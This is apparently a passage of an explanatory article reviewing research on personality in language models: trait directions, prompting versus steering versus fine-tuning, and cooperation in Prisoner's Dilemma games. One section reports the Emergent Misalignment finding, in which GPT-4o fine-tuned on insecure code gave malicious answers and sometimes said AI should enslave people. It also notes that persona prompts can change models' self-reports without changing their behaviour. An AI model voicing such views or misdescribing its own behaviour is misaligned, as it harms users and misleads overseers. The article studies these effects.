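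The researchers then extracted a direction for each of 385 scales from Qwen 2.5-7B. They had the model respond to scenarios as characters known for each trait, such as the cunning Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, and subtracted the average activations for one end of each scale from those for the other. This let them compare the correlation between every pair of traits in people's ratings with the similarity between every pair of directions in the model.

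The two tables correlated .77. Synonyms could explain some of that, since any model that knows English will treat "kind" and "nice" alike. But the correlation was still .71 when the researchers left out pairs of traits that people treat as nearly interchangeable. Naming well-known characters also raised the correlation, from .64 to .78, for 220 traits that the researchers could extract both with and without the names.

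Two dimensions, intellectual competence and warmth, accounted for 59 per cent of the variance in the model's directions. Psychologists found the same two dimensions in 1968 when they asked people which traits go together. Geng and colleagues think this organisation is present in language itself, so any system that learns from enough human writing will pick it up. That is plausible, but they tested only one model.

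The directions also transferred to dialogue. The researchers took lines spoken by 256 characters whom they hadn't used to extract the directions, and measured the model's activations as it processed them. The resulting profiles had a median correlation of .33 with people's ratings of the same characters. The profiles were misleading for characters whose speech differs from their behavior. For instance, Aladdin's clever lines made him look studious.

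The directions come from the model playing hundreds of characters, and they reflect how those characters' traits are related. None of this shows that Qwen itself is warm or competent. A generous, trusting novelist may know that misers are often suspicious and write both traits convincingly. Geng and colleagues point out that they didn't test whether the model uses the structure when it acts.

This knowledge could still affect behaviour, though. Suppose the directions for "warm" and "forgiving" each have a length of 1 and a cosine similarity of c, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Moving the activations α units along one direction also moves them αc units along the other. With a similarity of .6, moving them 5 units towards "warm" also moves them 3 units towards "forgiving". If both directions influence replies, changing one trait will also change others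 that go with it in people. Researchers could test this by steering a model towards warmth and checking whether it also becomes more forgiving in situations where warmth and forgiveness call for different replies.

### When narrow training changes everything

Training a model on one kind of behaviour can change others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. When they then asked it a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about a fifth of its answers were malicious, and it sometimes said that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no such answers, and training on secure code didn't have this effect.

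Training on insecure code also changed the model's opinions about humanity, which is strong evidence that something connects the behaviours. If the model had learned each one separately, this shouldn't have happened. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, so the connection is probably what the behaviour implies about the assistant's character.

But it doesn't show that one internal variable controls malice. Fine-tuning changes many weights at once, so the new behaviours could have several causes. The model also answered normally most of the time, which fits a model that has become more likely to play a malicious character better than one that is always malicious to the same degree. To identify a common cause, researchers need to reverse one internal change and see whether all the new behaviours disappear. *Persona Vectors* provides part of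 this evidence. Models that fine-tuning moved further along the direction for a trait showed more of that trait, and steering them back reduced it.

A single cause might produce both a model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour. Lu and colleagues summarise earlier research in which models fine-tuned to behave in a particular way could describe that behaviour without examples of it in the prompt. Another team reproduced this effect by adding a single direction to the activations. So self-reports can be accurate about a behaviour that training has just instilled, even though models' ordinary self-descriptions are poor guides to what they do.

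### Prompts, training and steering compared

A developer who wants a more extraverted chatbot can describe the character in a prompt, fine-tune the model or steer its activations. A prompt is easy to write and change, but its effect can fade over a long conversation, and some persona prompts have changed a model's self-reports without changing its behaviour. Fine-tuning alters the weights, so its effects last, but it may also change behaviour the developer meant to leave alone. Steering requires access to the activations, and the developer can adjust its strength.

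Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026), in *FATE-5*, compared examples of all three with their own method. It uses a small network to turn five target scores into 64 artificial tokens placed before the conversation. They trained the network on dialogues and questionnaire answers, then fine-tuned a small set of extra weights to make the conversation sound more natural.

In their main test, two chatbots with randomly chosen profiles talked to each other for ten turns, and a reader tried to tell which of them had more of a given trait. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

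| Method | Trait identified by people (%) | Naturalness rated by people (0–100) | Naturalness rated by judge models (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt stating the scores | 73 | 74 | 39 |
| Steering with trait directions | 79 | 20 | 3 |
| Trained network that adds to activations | 71 | 54 | 15 |
| Trained network that adjusts weights | 70 | 66 | 34 |
| FATE-5 | 79 | 68 | 43 |

Steering made traits easy to recognise but the conversation very unnatural. People found the plain prompt the most natural. It scored about five points lower on trait recognition, but that difference could easily be due to chance, since the human ratings covered only 50 dialogues.

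FATE-5 was better than the prompt at producing requested scores on questionnaires it hadn't trained on. Its average error was 9 to 12 points out of 100, compared with 18 to 25 for the prompt and about 29 for always giving the midpoint. But these questionnaires measured the same five traits as the ones used in training, so the comparison favours FATE-5. The questionnaire training also affected conversation. Judge models could identify the stronger trait 75 per cent of the time with this training, but only 51 per cent without it.

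Steering made traits recognisable in Llama's conversations, but the requested level correlated only .15 to .45 with the model's questionnaire scores, depending on how the researchers phrased the items. A developer who checked the steering with a questionnaire would conclude that it had hardly worked. Persona prompts that change only self-reports have the opposite problem.

Training can also shift a model's trait scores without targeting any trait. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued the next-token training of Llama 3 8B on different kinds of text, producing 11 variants with names such as "Legal Analyst" and "Literary Classicist". The variants' Big Five scores differed. Wang and colleagues report that texts with more commands produced more extraverted models, and that models with weaker social traits were better at complex reasoning.

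The training texts did change the models, but the researchers go too far in describing the link between texts and traits as causal, because legal and literary texts differ in many ways besides how often they contain commands. To isolate the effect of commands, they would need to vary them while keeping everything else the same. The evidence linking traits to reasoning is even weaker. Five traits and 14 subject scores allow 70 correlations, of which three or four would be significant by chance. The trait scores also come from variants of a base model, and base models have given incoherent answers to other personality questionnaires.

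Behaviour that affects another player is a better test of whether a change of trait matters. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* found GPT-5 unusually conscientious on questionnaires, and also had three OpenAI models play repeated games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. The researchers used prompts to set one trait at a time to its highest or lowest value. Hedrih (2026) reports in *How steering an AI’s personality changes the way it interacts with others* that agreeableness was the main trait that increased cooperation, while the others had little effect.

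The models also cooperated more when a prompt told them their own questionnaire scores. This should have made little difference if the scores measured a disposition that already governed how the models played. The prompt probably worked as an instruction to play a considerate character.

*Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) found similar results by steering activations instead of changing prompts. Steering towards agreeableness or conscientiousness made models lie less and give up more for the common good. Since two quite different methods produced this effect on cooperation, it is unlikely to depend on the wording of one prompt.

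In both experiments, greater agreeableness also made models easier to exploit, though in the Prisoner's Dilemma this mainly affected the older models. The newer ones cooperated with partners who cooperated and were more cautious with those who didn't, so the same instruction to be agreeable produced different if-then profiles in different models.
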